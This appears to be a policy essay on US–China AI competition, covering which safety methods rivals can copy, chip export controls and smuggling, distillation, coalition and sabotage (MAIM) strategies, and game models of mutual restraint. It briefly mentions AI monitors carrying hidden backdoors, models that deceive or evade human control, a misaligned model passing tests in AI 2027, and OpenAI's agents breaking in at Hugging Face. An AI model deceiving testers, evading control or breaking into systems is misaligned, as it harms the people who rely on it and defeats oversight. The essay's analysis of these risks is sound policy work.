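Hecker thinks China was more interested in how Americans organised research than in any particular secret. China rebuilt its weapons laboratory on the American pattern, with large computers, modern experiments and its own graduate school, and it now has perhaps 600 nuclear weapons. He presents this as a Chinese achievement that Washington could not have prevented, and most of the arsenal's growth came after the laboratories stopped cooperating. Someone more worried about China could reply that it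 had already learned what to build from visits and exchanges. Both views may be right. AI companies should expect rivals to learn from them in the same way, because a seminar on testing also shows how a leading laboratory chooses its experiments and checks its results.

Evidence from civilian technology is mixed. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that Chinese officials put the expansion of nuclear power ahead of safety, and that their regulators could not keep up. Ding began his research from the opposite observation. He told Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds his work, that China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power and often leads the world on such measures. A good record so far is weak evidence about very rare disasters, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that China neglects safety whenever it tries to catch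 up. Airlines also have a commercial reason to be safe, since crashes lose them passengers, whereas a state may build an unsafe AI in the hope of winning a race.

### Which AI safety methods can a rival copy?

Many AI safety methods are more like the early locks than the later ones. Researchers publish them, and a competent team can reproduce them from the paper. American and Chinese engineers also know each other far better than the two countries' nuclear weapons designers did. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety.

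But a rival may readily adopt a safety method because it is also useful for something else. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that RLHF can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom. RLHF also makes models more helpful, so rivals adopted it without being pressed to.

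Tests carry a different danger. To learn the worst a model can do, a developer has to draw out its full ability, and the techniques for this can also improve the model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and later became part of the standing instructions for some reasoning models. A detailed test of hacking skill can also be used to train a model to hack better.

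Interpretability research has occasionally inspired more efficient AI designs. RAND notes that these designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of chips, as Chinese developers are.

| Safety method | Can a rival copy it from a description? | Main danger for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for reporting incidents | Yes | Small, if reports leave out technical details |
| Agreed warning signs and responses | Yes | Small |
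| Training methods such as RLHF | Mostly | They also make models more useful |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | In outline | Details may help to produce the ability |
| Interpretability tools | Partly, but results depend on access to the model | Discoveries may improve model design |
| Checks on chips and data centres | In outline, but building them takes knowledge of the hardware | Visits may reveal secrets or weak points |

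Bucknall and colleagues judge four areas of work by whether sharing would advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or create a chance for sabotage. They consider common protocols and research on verification easier to share than evaluations (tests of what models can do) and infrastructure such as joint computing clusters. Protocols are easier to share because they can codify what both sides already know, but this also limits their value. Two developers who write down their shared knowledge of testing will not learn how to detect a fault that only one of them has found.

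Verification looks like the odd one out, because inspectors in a data centre might learn a great deal. But researchers can develop a method for measuring how much compute a training run used without making anyone's models better. Working on it together from the start also gives both sides more reason to trust the result. (Its use in treaties comes later.)

The American company in the opening case could share much of its finding by publishing its evidence and an outline of the test that exposed the fault. The Chinese company could then check its own model. If the full test became public, a high score would no longer reassure anyone else, because a developer could train its model on the test. But a developer that wanted to know whether its own model had the fault could keep the test out of training and still learn something.

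A repair might be harder to share. If it depended on the details of one model's training, the two companies' engineers would have to discuss how each had built its model, which would put them in the same position as the weapons designers in the 1990s.

### Backdoors in accepted help

China might fear that a program American engineers supplied to monitor its models could report back to Washington or fail on command, much as Pakistan feared a kill switch. The United States would have reason for suspicion too, because Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner in developing verification tools could hide a flaw that later allowed it to cheat.

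As a remedy, they suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to look for flaws. They also point to international standards for encryption, under which countries agree on a method and each builds its own version. A laggard that distrusts the leader can adopt a shared method more safely than a finished device. Roughly the same thing happened with the early locks, because once the Soviet Union had the idea, it did not need American locks in its missiles.

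A safety tool is harder to check if it is itself an AI model. Engineers can read source code line by line, but nobody can yet read the billions of numbers in a trained monitor and rule out a hidden instruction. The laggard would have to train its own monitor, which uses compute. A cautious laggard may therefore accept American papers but refuse American models, without necessarily rejecting the safety advice.

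### AI safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes a policy called "AI safety in parallel", based on this kind of limited exchange. Each country makes its own systems safer because it considers this necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and experts meet to share warnings about new threats and ways to test for them, and to learn what the other side is doing. The policy doesn't require a binding agreement, though one would be welcome.

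He would most like the two countries to share ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. Where the details of a test would reveal too much about how to do the harm, they could discuss testing in more general terms. As a rule of thumb, he says, Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. If 2 per cent more capable means roughly what 2 per cent more compute would buy, the technique would move the adversary ahead by less than a week, on the estimates in the last section.

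The meetings can work even if Americans don't trust Chinese promises. An American cannot check on the spot whether a Chinese official takes a danger as seriously as he claims, but can usually tell from a long technical conversation whether he has thought about it. Hecker, for example, learned on his early visits that security at some Chinese nuclear sites was lax and that the scientists wanted to improve it. A government that knows nothing about its rival's safety work will probably assume the worst and race harder.

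Help can go in both directions. Sheehan thinks American regulators could learn from how China registers and tests AI services, without copying its censorship. RAND makes the same point about incident reporting, which all three Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required in some form. An exchange in which both sides teach is also easier for a proud laggard to accept. General Qian's demand for the words "mutually beneficial" suggests how much reciprocity can matter.

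Sheehan wants to keep export controls out of the talks. He says the United States should refuse if China offers to do more on safety in return for chips, because a government that adopts safety measures reluctantly will implement them badly. This argument is persuasive for research, which depends on people who want to find faults, but less so for simple measures such as reporting an incident within a day, which a reluctant government can still carry out properly.

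The approach is limited, as Sheehan largely accepts, because it asks each country to do only what it already considers in its interest. The Chinese company in the opening case might gladly accept the American test and still refuse to spend six months on it. If safety comes to require long delays, parallel efforts will not produce them, and Sheehan says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

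The two governments have begun to build the channel he describes, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, an endorsement by two leaders creates "a channel rather than a process". Economic officials have led the talks so far, as the last section described, but experts outside government have had more practice. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has worked with the American think tank Brookings since 2019. Its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) calls on the two countries to work together on AI governance.

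The topic they start with may also matter. Before the May summit, Hass and Chan noted in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that American Treasury officials had signalled interest in cooperating against threats from "nonstate actors". Nuclear terrorism gave American and Chinese experts common ground in the 2000s, and the threat of criminals or terrorists with AI might do the same. But methods for catching such people would do little to prevent a loss of control over AI.

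RAND's contingency frameworks of May 2026 are for a government that isn't ready to go even this far. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises them as starting from the premise that keeping the option of later engagement open serves American interests, and as proposing five lines of effort for doing so. The nuclear cases are the best argument for such preparation. When the United States wanted to help Russia, its engineers could build on existing relationships. RAND's 2025 commentary attributes the failures with China and Pakistan partly to a lack of earlier engagement, although Hecker's account suggests that the contacts with China existed and Washington would not let scientists use them. Preparation requires little of a government, but it can also become a way of putting off cooperation until after the accident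 it was supposed to prevent.

### When a safer method leads to riskier use

According to RAND, American policymakers feared that good locks on Pakistan's nuclear weapons could make them more dangerous. A government that worries about theft may keep its warheads apart from its missiles. Reliable locks stop a thief from using the weapons, so the government can assemble them and send them out to the field without that worry. But it could then launch them within minutes on a false alarm, which the locks don't prevent.

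This is risk compensation, taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. Economists have argued about it since 1975, when Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers in safer cars drove carelessly enough to cancel the benefit. Most later research has found that seat belts save lives overall, so compensation is usually partial. It may be greater in an AI race, because one state's risk-taking can make its rivals fear losing, and a state has more to gain from an AI system than a driver has from arriving early.

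A safety method can increase the risk of disaster by making a state willing to deploy a system it would otherwise hold back. Suppose that a state would gain 6 units from deploying a powerful AI system and lose 100 in a disaster. If the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 10, so the state doesn't deploy. If a rival then gives it a method that halves the risk, the expected loss falls to 5 and the state deploys. The method has worked as promised, but the world's risk from this system has risen from zero to 5 per cent. The state has an expected gain of 1 unit, while its neighbours share the danger and get none of the benefit.

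If deployment had been worth 12 units, the state would have deployed even at a 10 per cent risk, so the same method would have halved the risk for everyone.

The effect of sharing depends mostly on what the laggard would have done without help. Let a be the chance that it would have deployed anyway, r the risk if it deploys without the method, and s the share of that risk that the method removes. If the method makes deployment certain, sharing changes the overall risk from ar to (1 − s)r, which is lower when a is greater than 1 − s. The same calculation applies to a state that already uses AI and uses more of it as it becomes safer, as long as risk rises in proportion to use.

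| Share of risk that the method removes | Sharing helps if the chance of deployment without it was above | Or if use then grows to less than |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 75 per cent | 1.33 times its old level |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 2 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 times |

A method like the one in Sheehan's example is therefore worth giving to a laggard that is determined to race, but not to a hesitant one. The Chinese company in the opening case has already declined to wait, so a is close to 1 and even a modest method would help. The same is true of the laggard that gambles in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, where it is close behind a very hostile rival. Risk compensation is thus a weak reason to withhold help from the states whose refusal worries people most, but a better reason for caution towards a government that is holding its systems back because it fears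 them.

The calculation assumes that the laggard uses the safer system for the same work, but the laggard may use it for riskier work. RAND is concerned that China would put better-controlled AI into military and other critical roles, where a failure could start a crisis. If a method halves the chance of failure but leads a state to use the system where a failure does three times as much harm, the expected harm rises by half. The leader also has to consider the danger of a stronger competitor, which measures of accidents don't include.

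Withholding a method also has a drawback, and the benefit may not last. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, though it adds that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. That lead may be worth having if the method mostly adds capability, but if it mostly prevents accidents, the rival spends those months running a more dangerous system than it needs to.

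A laggard can also overrate the help. In the example with 6 units at stake, suppose the method removes only a quarter of the risk but the state believes it removes half. The real risk is then 7.5 per cent and the expected loss is 7.5 units, so the state deploys a system it would have held back if it had known the true risk. The leader would therefore have to include honest figures on how often the method fails, but it may be reluctant to reveal the weaknesses of a method it uses itself.

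Tests are less prone to this problem than controls. A control makes a system look safer to its owner, while a test may reveal an unknown fault and lead the owner to hold the system back. A passed test can still create false confidence, as it did in *AI 2027*, where China's own tests found nothing wrong with a misaligned model. But a leader worried about risk compensation could reasonably share its tests first, starting with those that expose deception, since a rival would learn little from them about how to build a stronger model.

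## Can the leader force or pay the laggard to comply?

A laggard that accepts the leader's tests may still refuse to wait for the results. The leader could then pressure it by denying it chips, organising a coalition against it or threatening its data centres, or it could offer something in return for waiting. So far, only denying chips has been tried on a large scale.

### Denying chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can use for frontier models. The controls are meant to widen the American lead, and they don't require China to test anything or slow down. If the Chinese company in the opening case were fifteen months behind instead of seven, the American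 company could spend six months on tests and still be nine months ahead. The controls therefore make it easier for the leader to follow its own advice, but they give the laggard no new reason to do the same.

The controls have probably kept China short of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Domestic production can't make up the shortfall soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 top-class chips in 2026, against 6.89 million from American producers.

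But Chinese models still trail by only half a year or somewhat more, so the controls have widened the gap in models much less than the gap in chips. Nobody knows how large the gap in models would be without the controls. It is small partly because Chinese companies use many chips they don't legally own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit). That is 14 per cent of the 20 million it gives as the total from leading chip designers.

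### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

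Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he said the company had complied with export law. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a supply chain in which the chips end up with "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia tried to inspect shipments to one buyer, Megaspeed, and stopped selling to it after coming to suspect that it "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Huang says Nvidia has found no proof of smuggling there. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls.

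Perfect enforcement would matter, but perhaps less than one might expect from a one-third cut in China's compute. If tenfold compute is worth 12 to 24 months of progress, as in the earlier estimate of the burden of safety rules, the cut would set China back by two to four months. That would help an American company that wanted six months for testing, but it would not cover the whole delay.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in a third country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide significant compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s, converted from the technical performance measure that Morrison Foerster gives. Linked data centres count as one, so splitting a large cluster between them doesn't avoid the rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies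 on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

### The H200 reversal

The Trump administration closed some routes but opened another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would deny licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Officials began to judge each application on its merits instead. The H200 is more useful than the H100, mainly because it has more memory, though Nvidia has since released better chips.

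The exporter has to show that American customers won't wait longer for their orders, and that shipments to China won't exceed half of what it has shipped to American users. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm what the chips can do. The buyer must screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. President Trump separately imposed a 25 per cent duty on such chips as they passed through the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Chinese developers wanted the chips, and the government asked for money and security measures in return, but none of its conditions concerns how the buyer tests its AI models or when it releases them.

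Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, said in January that chip sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Supporters of such sales often argue that China will be easier to influence if it depends on American chips than if it makes its own. Beijing seems to have understood this argument too. Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, but in July Kessler told Congress that exports so far were minimal (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, Beijing let in the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

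By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but its interim chief executive said, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping them (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

Fudan University's account of the Chinese view gives several reasons for the reluctance. Compulsory testing in America raised fears of backdoors, as American help with nuclear locks had in Pakistan. The charge on sales looked like a tax on China's development, and accepting the terms would have recognised Washington's authority over the supply chain. China also had a domestic industry to protect, which supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in the country in 2025. The government's caution left its own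 companies with less computing power. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong could have raised China's compute by 20 to 30 per cent.

### Copying the leader's models

A laggard that is short of chips can partly make up for the shortage by distillation. It sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch, because the leader has already done that work.

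Before the May summit, a White House memorandum accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and called for the government and AI companies to share more intelligence about these campaigns. In September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is a common technique and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

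American companies can close suspicious accounts, limit how much a customer can ask and hide a model's intermediate reasoning. Chinese developers can respond by spreading their questions over many accounts or buying access through resellers. A company that sells answers to millions of customers will find it hard to keep them from a particular competitor.

A developer that distils a model's coding ability doesn't have to copy its refusals, so distillation can spread capabilities faster than safeguards. But a laggard needs access to a model to distil it. If the American company in the opening case held its new model back for six months of tests, the Chinese company couldn't train on the model's answers during that time. This makes the delay somewhat less risky for the leader than the gap between the two companies alone suggests, provided that nobody steals the model itself.

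### A coalition of democracies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" that would combine pressure with a reward. Democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing their supply chains, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use the lead to build military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries that supported their coalition. Eventually, even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off giving up the contest and taking the same bargain.

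The best argument for the strategy starts from the fact that a laggard should settle for less if it expects to lose. Suppose that China values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −0.5, and that racing adds a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If China's chance of winning is w when no catastrophe occurs, racing is worth 0.85w − 0.075 to China, and an offer has to be worth more than that for China to accept it.

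| China's chance of winning if it races | Smallest share of the prize it would accept | The same, if it gives the promise only an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 27 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 10 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |

A wider lead thus means the leader has to offer less in the bargain. A coalition can widen the lead more than the United States could alone, because some of the most important suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines are in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. The strategy also doesn't require China to share American fears about loss of control, because a government that thinks those fears are exaggerated can still recognise that it is losing. The coalition's lead would also give it time to be careful, which neither government would have in a close race.

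The last column of the table contains a serious problem, because China would give up the race now in return for benefits later, when the coalition would be strong enough to break its word. Such a promise is worth most to a country that already trusts the coalition, and adversaries don't. The coalition could make the offer more believable by providing some benefits early, but those might help China catch up.

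Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has a more basic objection. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that the strategy almost guarantees that China will race as well and that both sides will cut corners. An ordinary arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because everyone loses if anyone builds artificial general intelligence before knowing how to control it. He says developers are closer to building it than to controlling it, and that most of their alignment work trains a model not to say bad things, which is different from training it not to have harmful goals. In his view, the coalition will therefore have no benefits to share, because it won't control the system that wins.

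Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling such a system. A company might reply that its plan is a trade secret, but Tegmark thinks that makes no sense, because a company that lost the race would much rather the winner had the plan than that the winner's machines took over. He also points out that regulators expect a numerical estimate of the risk before they approve dangerous technology. They require a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001 per cent an hour, and no AI company can offer a comparable figure for loss of control.

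This is a strong argument against hurrying, but it depends on how likely loss of control is. One reader replied to Tegmark that the disagreement is mostly about whether to fear loss of control more than permanent dictatorship, and guessed that Amodei considers dictatorship far more likely if nobody acts. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction, and the coalition would cut its probability from 50 to 10 per cent. That reduction would justify accepting up to 20 percentage points of added extinction risk. Someone who thinks racing adds 10 points should then support the coalition, while someone who thinks it adds 50 should agree with Tegmark. Events since 2024, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, have slightly strengthened Tegmark's case.

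Tegmark proposes instead that each country allow "tool AI", which is controllable and built for specific jobs, but hold back artificial general intelligence until its makers can prove it safe, as regulators do with new drugs. He expects countries to adopt such standards out of self-interest. The United States and China could then harmonise theirs and jointly press other countries to follow. But a general-purpose model that writes software and runs experiments falls somewhere between a tool and artificial general intelligence, so the two governments would have to agree where to draw the line and check that neither had crossed it.

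In practice the United States has put more effort into the coalition's pressure than into its generosity. Indonesia, Brazil and the other countries that need new chip licences are the kind that a growing coalition would want to recruit. The months of lead that the strategy would create would help safety only if someone used them for safety work. Amodei's own slowdown in September suggests that he might, but Bessent's refusal to consider a pause suggests that the government might use them to get further ahead.

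### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of pressure in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If one state tries to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might start by spying and covertly corrupting a training run, then launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb it. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the great powers are already close to deterring each other this way, because large AI projects are easy to attack and hard to defend.

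For the threat to work, each side has to know roughly what the other is building and how close it is to something decisive. Both need a shared idea of which projects would provoke an attack. Each must be able to do enough damage to cause a real delay, and the other must believe it would risk retaliation. The target also has to expect the attacks to end if it stops, or it has no reason to stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest making the arrangement more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation in advance, building data centres away from cities and giving rivals some view of what happens inside them.

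Critics doubt several of these conditions. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that AI progress, unlike a missile launch, is gradual and hard to see from outside. A state therefore can't tell when to act, they say, or be sure an attack would set its rival back for long. The same chips can also train models for medicine or for weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that telling military AI from civilian AI would require intrusive monitoring of a state's military and economic secrets.

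False alarms are a large part of the difficulty. A state might watch ten foreign projects, only one of which is a real bid for dominance. Its spies might recognise the real bid 90% of the time but also mistake each ordinary project for one 20% of the time. On average, they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.8 false ones, so if the state attacked after every alarm, two attacks in three would hit the wrong target.

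Defenders of the idea can fairly reply that deterrence doesn't need certainty. If a secret bid is worth 10 units when it succeeds and −20 when a rival wrecks it, a one in three chance of sabotage is enough to cancel the expected gain. But the target will try to prevent attacks. Karl Mueller's chapter describes how a state can make attacks on its AI projects less likely by hardening and hiding them, threatening retaliation, or making peace more rewarding. Hardening and hiding would weaken MAIM directly, because the strategy depends on projects that rivals can see and damage. Covert attacks are also hard to attribute. A state that doesn't know who corrupted its training run can't retaliate, but it also may not realize that the attack was a warning, and might mistake it for an ordinary fault.

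The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. This is some evidence that sabotage can delay a project, but not that threatening sabotage changes a government's mind.

MAIM is also a poor tool for enforcing safety advice. It mostly restrains whoever is closest to superintelligence, which for now means the United States. To delay China by six months by destroying computers, the United States would have to eliminate roughly half of China's compute. Bombing half of a nuclear power's data centres because one of its companies skipped some tests would be more dangerous than most of the models involved. Corrupting a single training run would be easier, but the damaged model might be less safe, and its owner might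 use it anyway.

James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can survive losing the race. If both governments accept this, neither should risk a war over a rival's data centre. The threat behind MAIM becomes credible mainly when one of them fears that AI is about to make its nuclear weapons useless. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that such a state might feel it had to strike first, so a mistake would be most dangerous when the threat is most credible.

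### Paying for restraint

A leader could also offer the laggard chips, lower tariffs or a share in the profits of AI in return for accepting a safety recommendation. The political scientist William Norris has set out three conditions under which economic pressure changes a state's policy, and *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's prize essay from China Focus, applies them to trade between the United States and China. The target must need the goods more than the sender needs to sell them, and it must have no good substitute for them. The demand must also be small compared with the interests at stake, because no amount of economic pain will make a state give up something it thinks it needs to survive.

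According to the essay, American trade policy met none of these conditions. Intel, Qualcomm and other American chip companies were earning more in China than at home, and China controlled roughly 70 per cent of the supply of rare earth minerals, so it could retaliate. Companies also avoided the tariffs by buying from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead, so China's share of American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024 while total imports kept growing. The implied demand was the largest obstacle, because Beijing believed that Washington wanted it to accept American dominance in advanced technology indefinitely, and no trade concession could make up for that.

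A trade of chips for safety tests would work better in some respects. China's share of Nvidia's revenue has reportedly dropped from over 20 per cent to about 5, so the United States would lose little by withholding chips. Huawei won't be able to replace them in quantity for years. China's best substitutes are smuggled and rented chips, so stricter enforcement would make licensed chips a more valuable reward. It would also be much easier for China to accept six months of testing than permanent inferiority.

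A six-month delay may still be too much for a company seven months behind. If tenfold compute is worth 12 to 24 months of progress, China would need 1.8 to 3.2 times its present compute to make up for the delay. Epoch AI's figures imply that it had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it would need another 1.6 to 4.3 million. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong fall well short, and Beijing didn't want even those on American terms. Supplying the chips would also make the laggard a stronger competitor after the pause, because it would keep them and could train faster than before.

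Sharing the profits avoids this problem because it makes second place better without speeding anyone up. In an example from RAND's model of two equal countries, the winner got 9 units and the loser 1, and the gain from accelerating was three times the loss. If the winner promised the loser just over 2.7 of its 9 units, accelerating against a careful rival would no longer bring a net gain, so neither country would have a reason to break joint restraint. But Congress would have to approve giving up about 30 per cent of the prize, which is a lot to ask. The promise also has the same weakness as the coalition's promise.

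Smaller demands are more realistic. A government could exchange a modest tariff cut for prompt incident reports, or make an export licence depend on a few tests before release. The China Focus essay suggests testing for models that improve themselves without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on their own. It notes that a company can escape a tariff by shipping goods through a third country, but can't evade a technical standard that way. The United States already has officials who could negotiate such a trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November chip rule, and the Treasury secretary leads the AI talks with China.

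### Pressure and enmity

Slowing a laggard down makes a gamble less likely to succeed, but it can also make the laggard more hostile and so more willing to gamble. In the earlier example, a laggard with a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster gambles if it thinks defeat is more than a third as bad as disaster. Suppose that chip controls cut its chance of winning to 10 per cent. It now gambles only if it thinks defeat is more than 60 per cent as bad as disaster. A government that thought defeat was 50 per cent as bad would stop gambling, and the controls would have made everyone safer. But a government that thought defeat was only 30 per cent as bad would not have gambled before the controls. If it came to see the leader as an enemy bent on keeping it down, it might raise that figure to 70 per cent and start gambling.

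The evidence on which effect is larger is mixed. The controls have made China more determined to make its own chips, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it would rather have too few chips than depend on Washington. But there is little sign that the controls have made China less careful with AI. Since 2022 it has introduced rules for generative AI and agreed to talks on its risks, and in November 2026 Xi met Trump days after the United States tightened the controls again. Beijing may regard chips and safety as separate subjects.

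A leader can reduce the enmity by saying what the pressure is for and what would end it. The United States has not done this. Its officials describe the chip controls as protecting American leadership, a goal China can't satisfy by testing its models for longer. Even if China made every safety improvement Washington wanted, it would still face the same restrictions, so the controls give it no reason to make any.

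## When is mutual restraint between rivals stable?

A laggard that will not wait alone might wait if the leader did too. In the opening case, both companies would spend six months on tests, and the Chinese company would still be seven months behind at the end. Mutual restraint is stable if neither side gains by cheating, given what the other can detect and do in time. Whether an agreement holds can therefore depend more on how quickly each side would notice cheating and respond than on how strong the temptation to cheat is.

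In arms control, a breakout is one party's secret or sudden return to restricted work, and the response window is the time the other party has to act before the breakout becomes decisive. Verification, the means by which each side checks on the other, is of little use unless it detects a breakout within that window.

### Would either side cheat a rival it trusted?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. As in RAND's coordination game, each state would pause if it were sure its rival would too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would race anyway. A government races because it thinks superintelligence would bring overwhelming power. If it is right, the race could easily provoke a war or end in loss of control, so it should prefer a joint halt.

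The two games can be very similar. The first column of values in the table comes from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University. The second column differs by one assumption.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| It advances while its rival pauses | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Both advance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 | 0.4 |

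In both columns, a country values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at a further 4, and it expects half of that control if both countries pause or both advance. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause and 40 per cent if both advance. The columns differ in the risk if only one country advances. At 20 per cent, cheating yields 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2, compared with 2.5 from a joint pause, so a country would cheat even if it fully trusted its rival to pause. At 40 per cent, cheating yields 2.2, which is less than a joint pause. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when the risk from one country advancing alone reaches 34 per cent.

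With the values in the second column, a country should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 67 per cent likely to pause too. An inspection can raise the country's confidence to that level even if it would expose only half of all cheats. Suppose the country initially puts the chance at 50 per cent. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance that the rival is complying rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 67 per cent.

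In a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors also have to make cheating unprofitable, which is harder. Gan's model assumes one, so it is the stricter test of an agreement. Katzke and Futerman may well be right about what a frightened government would want, but Bessent's view that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead fits the first column better.

### When only the leader stops

In Gan's model, if the leader halts alone and a laggard six months behind continues at full speed, the laggard takes 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six months because the laggard learns from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. At the start, 81 per cent of the laggard's progress comes from the leader and the rest from its own research.

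A simpler version holds the speed of the laggard's own research constant. If the laggard starts 100 points behind, it at first closes about 13 points a month by learning from the leader and 3.4 through its own research. Catching up takes 12 months, rather than the six it would take at that initial pace, because learning closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month and so slows as the gap shrinks. After six months the laggard is still 31 points behind, and it covers most of that distance through its own research. In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month (0.132 here) and u is the initial ratio of learning to own research (3.9).

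With the same ratio, the American company in the opening case would have 14 months before the Chinese company caught up. If it tested alone for six months, it would have eight months left, compared with one month if its rival kept up a constant pace.

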